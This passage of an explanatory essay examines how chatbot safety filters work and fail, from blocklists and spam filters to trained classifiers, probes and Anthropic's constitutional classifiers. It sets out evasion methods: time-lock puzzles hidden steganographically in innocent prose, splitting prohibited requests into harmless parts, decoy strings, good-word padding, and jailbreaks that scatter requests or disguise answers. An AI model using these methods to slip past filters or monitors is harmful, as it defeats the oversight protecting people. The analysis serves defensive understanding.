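Taken literally, the theorem would also rule out a notice on the bank's door, because two people could have agreed that "We close at five" stands for Maria Keller's address, and no reader can be sure that they haven't. But it would be absurd to blame the notice, since the address is in the agreement and whoever made the agreement already had it. The proof has the same weakness. Its swap specifies both texts, so a user who can describe the swap knows the forbidden text before the model answers.

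The number of different answers a filter allows limits how much the user can learn from one answer. Suppose a country has a million home addresses. Identifying one of them takes about 20 bits, since $\log_2 10^6 \approx 19.9$. If the assistant can give only 30 different answers, one answer carries at most $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits, which on average still leaves tens of thousands of possible addresses. If the assistant can write freely, it has far more than a million possible answers, and a single harmless-looking sentence could identify one address.

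The theorem's conclusion is therefore too strong for a small set of fixed answers, but the worry behind it is justified for free text. Glukhov and colleagues partly accept this. They write that a user who knows how to arrange letters into a forbidden text learns nothing new from a model that can only produce letters of the alphabet. They also argue that a small set of approved templates would be unlikely to leak anything the user doesn't know, because the encoded form of an unknown answer would have to match one of the templates by chance.

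They also concede that models in 2023 often made mistakes in arithmetic and so might not have carried out a complicated transformation correctly, although a model with a tool for running code could. This objection weakens as models improve. The theorem also doesn't apply to a filter that judges the request and the answer together, since the request may describe the transformation. Rice's theorem still limits such a filter when the request contains a program. They didn't consider filters that inspect a model's internal workings. They conclude that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security and use measures such as access controls.

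### Harmless parts of a prohibited whole

Harmless answers can combine into a prohibited one in free text as well as in a menu. Glukhov and colleagues observe that any long text consists of smaller parts, and ultimately of single letters, which a useful model must be allowed to produce. If the user collects permitted parts and assembles them, a filter that judges each answer separately never receives the whole text.

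Statisticians know this problem from confidential data. Suppose the bank's assistant may state the average balance of a group of customers but not any individual's balance. It reports that the ten customers in Mill Lane have an average balance of €5,000, and that the nine other than Maria Keller have an average of €4,000. Although neither answer states her balance, anyone can work out from the two that it is $10 \times 5{,}000 - 9 \times 4{,}000 = 14{,}000$ euros.

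This doesn't depend on how the filter decides, so it affects filters for wording as much as filters for meaning. A filter that remembers earlier answers can catch some combinations, but not if the parts come from conversations it has no record of. The user does have to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that users often don't know this, and think the risk has to be assessed separately for each use. They add that the user needs less knowledge if the model's answers go to another program, because that program may combine them.

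### Puzzles that take too long for the filter

Cohen's and Rice's proofs allow a filter unlimited time. In practice, an input filter has to use much less compute than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this gap in compute can be enough to defeat the filter.

In this setting, the filter's designer can train it on real data and may send the model test prompts, but once in use, the filter can't inspect the model's internal workings. Ordinary users send highly varied innocent prompts, and the filter has to accept nearly all of them. The theorem is that for any such source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

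The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve, even for somebody with many computers. To make one, a person multiplies two large primes $p$ and $q$ to get $n$, and picks a random number $r$. The solution is

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

the remainder after squaring $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in all, and dividing by $n$. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The puzzle's maker has a shortcut, because anyone who knows $p$ and $q$ can replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

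With $n = 77$, $r = 3$ and $t = 10$, squaring $r$ ten times and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time gives 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9 and 4. Somebody who knows that $77 = 7 \times 11$ can first divide $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ by $(7-1) \times (11-1) = 60$, which leaves a remainder of 4. They then need only $3^4 = 81$, which takes two squarings instead of ten and also leaves 4 when divided by 77. In a real puzzle, $n$ has hundreds of digits, so nobody can find its factors in a reasonable time, and $t$ can be in the billions.

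Ball and colleagues use the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random digits, which a filter could refuse, so they hide the string in ordinary prose. A text generator normally chooses at random among plausible next words, but the attacker's program uses the digits to choose. The result reads like an innocent prompt. The model in the proof works out which choices produced the text, recovers the digits, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. The filter can recover the digits too, but it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the digits are practically indistinguishable from random ones.

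Such a filter's recall on the hidden requests is almost the same as its false-alarm rate on innocent ones. If it blocks 1 per cent of innocent prompts, it catches about 1 per cent of the hidden harmful ones. The theorem covers pattern filters because they are fast, and it also covers trained classifiers that are much smaller than the model.

It is less clear how much faster than the model a filter has to be for the theorem to apply. In the formal version, the model does about $t$ steps of work for each token, and the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than $t^\epsilon$, for some constant $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 that Ball and colleagues don't specify. If $\epsilon$ were one half and $t$ were a trillion, the theorem would cover filters limited to roughly a million steps. It doesn't cover a filter that does half as much work as the model. Ball and colleagues object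 that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need checking, and that one might as well use it in place of the model.

The theorem also requires varied prompts. If the bank's customers can choose only among thirty buttons, a prompt can't contain a puzzle, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Three related theorems drop the requirement that the filter be faster than the model, but each needs another assumption in its place.

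| What the filter checks | Additional assumption | What has to be hard to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | the model and the attacker share a secret key | reversing some function that is easy to compute |
| Prompts | the attacker knows a public key that belongs to the model | breaking public-key encryption |
| Answers | how harmful an answer is depends on a message hidden in it | solving a time-lock puzzle |

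The two results with keys apply only if somebody built the model to cooperate with attackers. The result about answers has little bearing on the bank's problem, because an employee can see at once whether an answer contains Maria Keller's address. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to construct if harm is easy to recognise. They have in mind cases such as a long business plan whose harmful effects nobody can easily foresee.

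All of these theorems are about models that exist in the mathematical sense. In the main proof, Ball and colleagues take an arbitrary model and add a routine that searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle. They admit that the resulting model may behave in a contrived way, but they cite a 2016 theft of more than 60 million dollars from contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, through a weakness that had once seemed artificial. The theft is a good reason not to dismiss a theoretical weakness, but it isn't evidence that any particular model has this one. Ball and colleagues didn't test any deployed filter, and their theorem doesn't give a miss rate.

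The theorem shows that some models, though not necessarily all, defeat every filter that runs much faster than they do. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* overstates this result by claiming that any safety system that uses fewer computational resources than the model will always have vulnerabilities.

The main proof also depends on this one method of making time-lock puzzles, which a large quantum computer could break. Cryptographers have designed other methods that might resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether the proof works with them.

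A filter could also rewrite every prompt before passing it on, which might destroy a hidden message without detecting it. Ball and colleagues show that this fails if someone can make a suitable watermark (a hidden statistical mark in generated text) that survives the same kind of rewriting. Their result doesn't cover rewriting too heavy for the watermark to survive, but heavier rewriting is more likely to alter what an innocent user asked.

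## What repairs to a pattern filter achieve

The bank's filter missed 40 requests for ordinary reasons, such as a synonym or a typing error, and the bank can fix some of these misses. Spam and malware filters from 2002 to 2008 show what such repairs gain and which new errors they cause, but their error rates don't carry over to a chatbot today.

### Cleaning up more of the text

The easiest repair is to clean up the text more before matching. The bank's program already removes capitals and extra spaces. One entry would cover many forms if the program also replaced accented letters with plain ones, turned digits back into the letters they resemble, and reduced words to their stems, so that "addresses" becomes "address".

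Each step also makes some innocent texts look like prohibited ones. If the program removes all spaces to catch words typed with spaces between the letters, "help in" becomes "helpin", which contains "pin". If it reduces words to stems, "A letter came to my home addressed to somebody else" contains "home address", so the bank blocks a customer reporting misdirected post.

Cleaning up text before filtering it can also destroy evidence. The programmer Paul Graham wrote a spam filter that estimated, for each word, the probability that an email containing it was spam. His first version ignored capitals and gave "free" a probability of 0.76 wherever it occurred. In *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), Graham reports that a version that distinguished words by capitalization and location gave "free" in the body of an email 0.65 and "FREE" in the subject line 0.9999. In his *So Far, So Good* (2003),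 "Viagra" has a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998, so a program that corrected the spelling first would lose the stronger evidence of spam. Much of Graham's own mail was about spam and mentioned Viagra innocently, so the gap would be smaller for most people.

Keeping capitals also led the new version to block a genuine email from Egypt, because its author had written it entirely in capitals. When Graham had no data on the exact form of a word, he used a less specific form. The bank could similarly keep the original message and treat a match that appears only after clean-up as more suspicious.

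### Accepting near matches

Fuzzy matching catches misspellings that clean-up doesn't undo. It usually uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. "Hom" is one edit from "home", and "hoem" is two, because swapping two letters takes a deletion and an insertion.

Suppose the bank allows near matches for "home" in the phrase "home address" but still requires "address" exactly.

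| Edits allowed | Other strings that match "home" | Misspellings caught | Ordinary words that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | none |
| 1 | 230 | "hom", "hime", "hoome" | "some", "come", "hope" |
| 2 | more than 20,000 | also "hoem", "hmoe" | also "name", "phone", "time", "have" |

If the filter allows one edit, it blocks "I sent you some address details last week", because "some" is one edit from "home". If it allows two, it also blocks "Please correct my name, address and phone number", because the clean-up has removed the comma and "name" is two edits from "home". Customers write "name, address" so often that the false alarms from allowing a second edit would probably far outnumber the misses it prevented.

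Some programs count a swap of neighbouring letters as one edit, so a one-edit limit catches "hoem" without also matching "name". Allowing edits also causes fewer false matches in long words than in short ones. Few English words other than "dress" and "redress" are within two edits of "address", for example. The bank could therefore allow no edits in short words and one or two in long ones. But fuzzy matching only handles misspellings, so it would still miss "place of residence" used in place of "home address".

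### Exceptions and context

In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) describes an earlier filter of his that let through any email containing a word on a list of exceptions. The list included "Lisp", a programming language he often wrote about, and his postcode, which kept receipts from online shops from being blocked. He compared such a word to a password for sending him mail, but a spammer who learned the word could also use it to get past the filter.

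Context rules are narrower because they check only the words around a match. If the bank exempts "home address" only when the word before it is "my", it still blocks "How do I change the home address on my account?" If it accepts "my" anywhere within five words, that question gets through, but so does "My friend needs the home address of Maria Keller."

More context also means more entries. Graham's filter at first distinguished about 23,000 words and similar strings, and about 187,000 once it accounted for capitals, exclamation marks and position. Graham pointed out that this spreads the same examples over more entries, so some forms have too few to judge by. Someone who writes context rules by hand has the same problem, since she has to foresee combinations she may never have seen used.

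### Adding up points

A blocklist refuses a message if it matches a single entry. SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, instead assigns points to each rule and marks an email as spam if the total for all matching rules reaches a threshold, 5 by default. The scores below come from one of the score sets in Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file*.

| What the rule looks for | Points | Running total |
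|---|---|---|
| The greeting "Dear Friend" | 2.577 | 2.577 |
| A money-back offer | 1.232 | 3.809 |
| A low price | 1.464 | 5.273 |
| Delivery only through trusted mail servers | −1.000 | 4.273 |

An email that matches only the first three rules scores 5.273 points and is classified as spam, though no single phrase would have been enough. If it also came through trusted servers, its score stays below the threshold and it is delivered.

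Up to version 3.0.0, Apache SpamAssassin set its scores with a genetic algorithm. It later used a perceptron, a very simple neural network. According to the score file, the aim is roughly one false alarm in 2,500 legitimate emails at the default threshold. *Mail::SpamAssassin::Conf* nevertheless calls that threshold "quite aggressive", and the project suggests a threshold of 8 or 10 for an internet provider. Either would let the email in the table through.

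The right scores also depend on who receives the mail. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* advises medical organisations to lower the scores for drug names, and mortgage brokers to lower those for debt. It also describes a spam message that scored 1.3 on a system with a threshold of 9. Doubling the score of the strongest rule it matched, which detects repeated exclamation marks in the subject line, would still leave the total at about 2. Adding up points helps when a message contains several weak signs that the rules cover, but "Where does Maria Keller live?" would score nothing until somebody wrote a rule for it.

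Negative points let a sender add words that pull a message's score back below the threshold, whereas added words can't undo a match with a plain substring blocklist. Senders could also test their mail in advance, since anyone can run SpamAssassin. By January 2003 a company was offering to do this for them, according to Graham.

### Patterns learned from examples

SpamAssassin's developers still had to write the rules before a program could score them. Security researchers had programs write the patterns too, to detect worms, which are programs that spread across a network by sending a specially constructed request to a server with a flaw. Experts needed hours or days to write a pattern, or signature, for a new worm, and by then it could have infected many machines.

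The first systems looked for one long string shared by all copies of a worm. A polymorphic worm, which encrypts most of itself differently in every copy, may have no such string. Newsome, Karp and Song observed in *Polygraph* (2005) that such a worm must still keep several short pieces unchanged. The server won't reach the flawed part of its program unless the request contains certain standard words, and the worm has to supply a value that redirects the server to the worm's own code. Harmless traffic also contains each of these pieces, but rarely all of them together.

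Polygraph starts with a pool of suspicious requests and a pool of harmless ones. It extracts every string of at least two bytes that occurs in several suspicious requests, and builds one of three kinds of signature:

- A conjunction requires all the strings that the suspicious requests share, in any order.
- A token subsequence also requires them to appear in a fixed order.
- A Bayes signature gives each string a score and sets a threshold for the total, much as SpamAssassin does.

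Polygraph finds the order by lining up two requests at a time. It adds a point for every matching character and subtracts 0.8 for every gap between matches. For example, "oxnxexzxtwox" and "ytwoyoynyeyz" share the scattered letters o, n, e, z and the unbroken word "two". The letters score $4 - 3 \times 0.8 = 1.6$ and the word scores 3, so Polygraph keeps the word. A signature made of the four scattered letters would match 54.8 per cent of random 1,000-byte strings.

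Newsome and colleagues used 125,301 recorded web connections to test signatures for a worm that attacks the Apache web server. Every signature in their table caught all copies of the worm.

| Signature | Ordinary connections flagged | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Longest shared string | 92.5% | 115,900 |
| Best single string | 0.008% | 10 |
| All shared strings, any order | 0.0024% | 3 |
| All shared strings, fixed order | 0.0008% | 1 |

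The Bayes signature did no better than the best single string. Three samples of the worm were enough for a good signature, but signatures built from two samples were so specific that they missed all other copies.

In this test the worm varied at random, and nobody was trying to mislead Polygraph. Newsome and colleagues foresaw that a worm could carry extra fixed strings at first and drop them later. A signature that required those strings would then stop matching the worm.

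The bank can't expect its filter to do as well, even if nobody uses such tricks, because there are hardly any words a stranger must use to ask for an address.

### How many mistakes an attacker can force

*Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) proves that misleading strings are a problem for every program that learns patterns this way. In the paper's setting, the true signature is a set of $n$ critical strings, and a request is malicious exactly when it contains all of them. The attacker creates decoys for each critical string that look just as likely to the learner, which leaves $r$ candidates for each one and $r^n$ possible signatures. The learner labels each request as malicious or harmless, then finds out the correct label and can revise its signature before the next request arrives.

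An attacker can force any deterministic learner to make at least

$$n \log_2 r$$

mistakes. To see why, take a request that contains every candidate for all the critical strings except one, and half the candidates for that one. It is malicious only if the true string is in that half. The learner has no basis for choosing, and for any fixed method there is some true signature that makes its answer wrong. Its mistake rules out only half the candidates, so the attacker can repeat this $\log_2 r$ times for each of the $n$ strings.

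The minimum is much higher for a learner that may make only one kind of mistake. The table uses $n = 4$ and $r = 16$.

| Learner | Mistakes an attacker can force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | $n \log_2 r$ | 16 |
| Makes random choices | $\tfrac{1}{2}\, n \log_2 r$ on average | 8 |
| Must never block a harmless request | $n(r-1)$ misses | 60 |
| Must never miss a malicious request | $r^n - 1$ false alarms | 65,535 |

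A learner that must never block a harmless request has to let through a malicious one that is missing just one decoy, because the missing string might have been critical. It then rules out only that decoy as a critical string. A learner that must never miss a malicious request has to block every request that contains one candidate for each critical string, and each false alarm eliminates one of 65,536 combinations.

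These bounds hold for any learner, however sophisticated, and for any form of signature. They apply when the attacker knows which traffic features the learner uses, though not its exact settings, and can find decoys that resemble the critical strings. The learner receives only correct labels, which helps it.

The bounds limit the total number of mistakes, not the error rate. Sixteen mistakes would hardly matter among millions of requests, and Venkataraman and colleagues note that an algorithm called Winnow makes at most $n(\log r + \log n)$ mistakes. But the total stays finite only because the true signature never changes. If the attacker can change it, the learner may never finish learning it. The bank is also worse off because nobody tells it about most of its misses.

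The minimum number of mistakes falls if the critical strings seldom occur together in normal traffic. If $d$ is the share of them that do occur together, the proven minimum for learners that add up weighted features is $\log_{1/d} r$. In the example, that is four mistakes if only two of the four strings ever occur together in normal traffic. This result covers only learners that must be right about malicious requests and normal traffic but can be wrong about anything else. *ERASER* describes a signature learner with a related approach. It chooses strings that rarely appear in normal traffic and forces each successful evasion to reveal information about the true signature.

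In *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (2007), Song, Locasto and colleagues concluded that self-changing malicious code varies too much to model effectively, and that modelling normal content is more promising.

### From rules to word statistics

Spam filtering had already begun to use normal content as evidence. Graham spent about six months writing rules by hand before giving up on them. In *A Plan for Spam*, he writes that searching for the single word "click" caught 79.7 per cent of his spam with 1.2 per cent false alarms, but that the last few per cent were very hard to catch and stricter rules blocked more genuine mail. He also objected to SpamAssassin's points because nobody knows what a point means, whereas probabilities have a clear meaning and a rule for combining them.

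His program counted the words in about 4,000 spam and 4,000 genuine emails and gave each word a spam probability. He counted words in genuine mail double, to reduce false alarms. For a new email, the program took the 15 words whose probabilities $p_i$ were furthest from 0.5 and calculated

$$P = \frac{\prod p_i}{\prod p_i + \prod (1-p_i)}$$

It treated the email as spam if $P$ was above 0.9. In Graham's mail, "madam" had a probability of 0.99 and "shortest" 0.047. An email with only "madam" as evidence would count as spam, but one with both words gets

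$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.047}{0.99 \times 0.047 + 0.01 \times 0.953} \approx 0.83$$

and goes through. The formula assumes that words occur independently of each other, which isn't true of real text, but the filter worked well anyway.

Graham reported in 2002 that his statistical spam filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spams and had blocked no genuine email. The filter was trained and tested on one person's mail, and a test on about 4,000 genuine emails can't establish that the false-alarm rate is zero. By January 2003 he had found five false alarms in about 7,740 genuine emails, or 0.06 per cent, and the filter had missed 4 of about 1,750 spams in a month. An earlier statistical filter by Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin had caught only 92 per cent of spam, with a false-alarm rate of 1.16 per cent. Graham attributed the difference partly to their small training set and their decision to ignore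 email headers.

Some of the spam that one programmer's filter still missed used the same words as his ordinary mail. For example, emails from companies offering contract programming got through.

Spammers responded by padding their messages with innocent words, which exploits the same weakness as negative points. At first they used random dictionary words or passages from books and news articles. In August 2003 Graham was still catching over 99.7 per cent of his spam, because the padding didn't resemble his legitimate mail.

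Better-chosen words got spam past filters that served many people. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of statistical filter on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words to spam made it easier to catch. But when they added words that were common in ordinary English and rare in spam, 150 or fewer were enough to get half of the blocked spam past either filter. An attacker who could send test messages and learn which ones the filter blocked needed only 30.

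Lowd and Meek found in preliminary tests that frequent retraining helped, because the filter learned that the added words now also appeared in spam. But in an experiment described in Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), training on padded spam made a filter more likely to classify any message as spam, so it blocked more genuine mail. The experimenters proposed that filters ignore common words, which an attacker can easily guess, and rely on words particular to each user's mail.

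## Classifiers that judge meaning

Graham's spam filter was already a classifier, but it scored each word separately and ignored word order. It would give the same score to "Give the customer the address of the bank" and "Give the bank the address of the customer". Companies now usually build their chatbots' classifiers from language models, which process each word together with the words around it.

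### From a request to a score

Suppose the stranger types "Where does Maria Keller live?", which matches nothing on the bank's blocklist. The classifier splits the text into tokens and represents each one by a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its layers then repeatedly adjust each vector based on the others, so "live" ends up with different numbers here than in "live exchange rates". At the end, one vector represents the whole message.

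Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, describe the last step for classifiers they trained themselves. If $x_1, \dots, x_d$ are the numbers in the final vector, the classifier multiplies each by a learned weight, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$z = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A total of $z = 0$ gives a score of 0.5, $z = 3$ gives 0.95 and $z = -3$ gives 0.05. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter blocks every message that scores above it.

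To set the weights, developers collect texts that people or other models have labelled as prohibited or permitted. A training program then adjusts the weights a little at a time so that prohibited texts score higher and permitted ones lower. It usually adjusts the earlier layers as well.

The classifier can recognise new wordings because its developers start from a model that has already learned to predict words in a huge amount of text. "Where does she live?" and "What is her address?" appear in similar surroundings and get similar answers, so the model tends to give them similar vectors. Two vectors $x$ and $x'$ that are close together can't have very different totals, since

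$$|z - z'| \le \|w\|\,\|x - x'\|$$

If a classifier has learned to give "Where does Maria Keller live?" a high score, it will probably give a paraphrase a high score too, even one that never appeared in its training data. It may also give "Wo wohnt Maria Keller?" a high score if it has learned German. But some paraphrases may be too different from the training examples to score high. The classifier also gives the question the same score whether a stranger or Maria Keller herself types it.

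### Moving the threshold

Kezins and colleagues used older or fairly small language models to build three classifiers for toxic text, and tested each on 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts. The counts below are calculated from their reported precision and recall.

| Underlying model | Threshold | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 14 | 6 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 15 | 25 |
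| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 0 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0 | 3 |

Lowering the threshold for the BERT classifier removes 14 misses and adds 53 false alarms. The much larger Llama model has fewer of both, which no change of threshold could achieve. The lower thresholds produce zero misses because the team set them at the lowest score that any of the 100 toxic texts received. Another 100 toxic texts might include one that scores lower.

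The bank might set its threshold by weighing the harm of misses against the harm of false alarms. This works only if scores match actual frequencies, so that about 30 per cent of messages scoring 0.3 are prohibited. In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) found an average gap between scores and actual frequencies of 13 percentage points for a classifier based on word statistics, and about one point for a neural classifier trained on the same kind of text.

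### Guard models, written policies and probes

A guard model is a separate model trained only to sort texts. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 0.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while its competitors have 7 to 27 billion. It takes a list of labels followed by the text and scores all the labels in one pass. A harm category applies if its score is at least 0.5. One of the 14 categories covers requests for personal data such as addresses, as in the bank's case.

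GLiGuard classifies a prompt as unsafe if it either labels the prompt unsafe overall or detects any harm category. The developers also tested a check for known attack methods. Adding both the harm-category and attack checks to the overall label raised F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 93.4 to 98.7 on a benchmark of clearly harmful prompts, but lowered it from 73.0 to 66.9 on one with more borderline cases. Extra checks in a trained model add false alarms much as extra blocklist entries do, so the developers left the attack check out of the final rule.

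The small model took 26 milliseconds to classify a short text, compared with 426 for an 8-billion-parameter guard model that generates its verdict word by word. The small model's average F1 on prompts was 87.7, and the best of the larger models reached 89.4.

Instead of training a guard model, a company can give a general-purpose language model its written policy and ask whether a message breaks it. The bank could write "customers may ask for their own address but nobody else's" and add the logged-in customer's name to each message. An employee could then change the policy by editing a paragraph, without collecting new examples or retraining anything.

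This is slower and more expensive. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as a filter, without special training, in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. It took 7.22 seconds and cost about one US cent per conversation, while Meta's guard model LlamaGuard took 0.028 seconds. (The paper's text gives these times in milliseconds, but its table gives seconds, which is far more plausible for a reasoning model.) At that price, the bank would pay $960 to check 100,000 messages, though its customers' messages would be shorter than the multi-message attacks in the test.

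A probe needs no second model because it uses activations, the vectors a language model already calculates at every layer as it processes a request and writes its answer. The probe multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results, using the same formula as above. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates the computation required for a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each. The probe needs about $2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$ operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

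But building a probe requires access to the main model's internals, so a bank that rents a model from another company can't add one. Chen points out that a probe is also tied to one model and can't screen a message before that model starts to process it. However, Ball and colleagues' theorem about fast filters doesn't cover probes, because it assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals.

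### Written rules as a source of training data

The most thoroughly documented classifiers are those Anthropic built to protect its Claude models. They cover only questions that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version.

Its developers began with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what is and isn't allowed. Under these rules, for example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the treaty against chemical weapons. Language models then used the rules to write large numbers of training examples. The developers made variations of these and added large pools of harmless text to limit false alarms. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules, generate new examples and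 retrain.

They trained two classifiers on this data. One judged the user's request, and the other judged Claude's answer as Claude wrote it, so the system could stop it partway through.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 per cent and computing costs by 23.7 per cent. Anthropic had offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on many prohibited questions, and participants found one.

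Later tests exposed a weakness in judging requests and answers separately. Some attackers scattered a prohibited request among harmless material. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the request. The disguises also made the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions under two such attacks, its accuracy dropped from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent under one and 32.3 per cent under the other. They thought the large difference between the two meant attackers could probably find disguises that reduced accuracy less.

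### One classifier for the whole exchange

Anthropic's researchers therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which judges the answer so far together with the request. Glukhov and colleagues' theorem about disguised answers also doesn't apply to such a filter. But the new classifier used 50 per cent more computing power than the old pair, because a larger model had to process every answer.

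A cascade reduced the cost. A cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to an expensive classifier, which decides whether to refuse. If the cheap classifier costs $c_1$ per exchange, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and a share $e$ of exchanges goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

In the first version of the cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. If the second classifier's compute is $c_2 = 1$, the total is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$, and the first classifier accounts for 77 per cent of it. The final version replaces the first classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5 per cent of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure.

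Of a million exchanges, the probe sends about 55,000 to the second classifier, and the system flags about 500. A false alarm by the probe uses a little more computing time but doesn't itself cause a refusal. If the probe misses a prohibited exchange, the second classifier never receives it and can't correct the mistake.

For the exchanges it does receive, the system combines both totals:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

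The probe and the separate classifier together missed fewer attacks than either did alone. On attempted jailbreaks, their scores agreed less than those of two separate classifiers did, so each could make up for some of the other's errors. The researchers chose the best weights for their comparisons using the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

Training the probe was harder than its simple formula suggests, because it has to give a score after every token while the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one later turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared beginning towards 0.5, because one copy is labelled harmless and the other harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each position $t$ in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$, where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's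 average total over the last 16 tokens. A position with an average of 3 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one with an average of −5, so the harmless beginning can keep its low score. If a harmless exchange contains a high-scoring passage, that passage dominates the penalty, which is appropriate because a single flag would cut off the answer. Averaging over 16 tokens keeps one odd token from triggering a refusal. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests, the best probe let roughly 1.4 per cent of attacks succeed.

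### How large the improvement is

| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | request and answer separately | request and answer together |
| Reported refusals | 0.38% added on harmless requests | 0.05% of production traffic |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Universal jailbreaks found | one | none that answered all eight test questions, in about 1,736 hours |

Anthropic says refusals fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the two rates come from different measurements. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design for their own comparison, it refused only 0.073 per cent of production traffic. The new system's rate is about a third lower. The exchange classifier and the first cascade refused less than the new system, at 0.038 and 0.036 per cent. Most of the fall from 0.38 per cent must therefore have causes other than the new design, perhaps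 different threshold settings or different traffic.

Anthropic's announcement also calls the 0.05 per cent a refusal rate "on harmless queries", while the paper defines it as the share of all queries flagged. The researchers measured it in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, in which a system normally records its decisions without acting on them. Some of the flagged queries may have been prohibited, but the paper doesn't report how many. At that rate, the system flags 500 queries in a million. If 100 of the million are prohibited and it catches them all, its precision is 20 per cent, and if only 10 are, it is 2 per cent.

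The saving in computing is easier to confirm. The new system uses 3.5 per cent as much computing as the rebuilt 2025 design. If that design added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run Claude, the new one adds about 0.8 per cent, close to the 1 per cent that Anthropic gives for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The same second-stage classifier would add a higher percentage for a company with a smaller main model.

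To test how hard the systems were to break, Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a strategy that got detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An answer passed if it contained at least half the relevant detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. The researchers counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
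|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 |

With so few successes, chance could explain much of the difference. If the final system were as easy to break as the 2025 design, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 15 per cent of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. Chance alone would produce such a gap less than 5 per cent of the time, though this estimate is rough because one person's attempts aren't independent of each other. The researchers also changed four of the questions and the rewards partway through.

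Anthropic's claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on defining one as a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. Elsewhere the paper defines it as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of questions, and the one vulnerability in the final system arguably meets that definition. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues add that ordinary software bugs can also open a way past a classifier, however accurate it is.

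### A classifier that blocked almost all of biology

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model, with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected and accepted many false alarms. Its tests had shown that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

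When the classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model, which by August was Claude Opus 5. This fallback makes a false alarm less disruptive than a refusal would be, because a student who asks about cells still gets an answer, so it makes sense to flag requests at a lower probability of harm. The fallback is less useful to professionals, and Anthropic said in August that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

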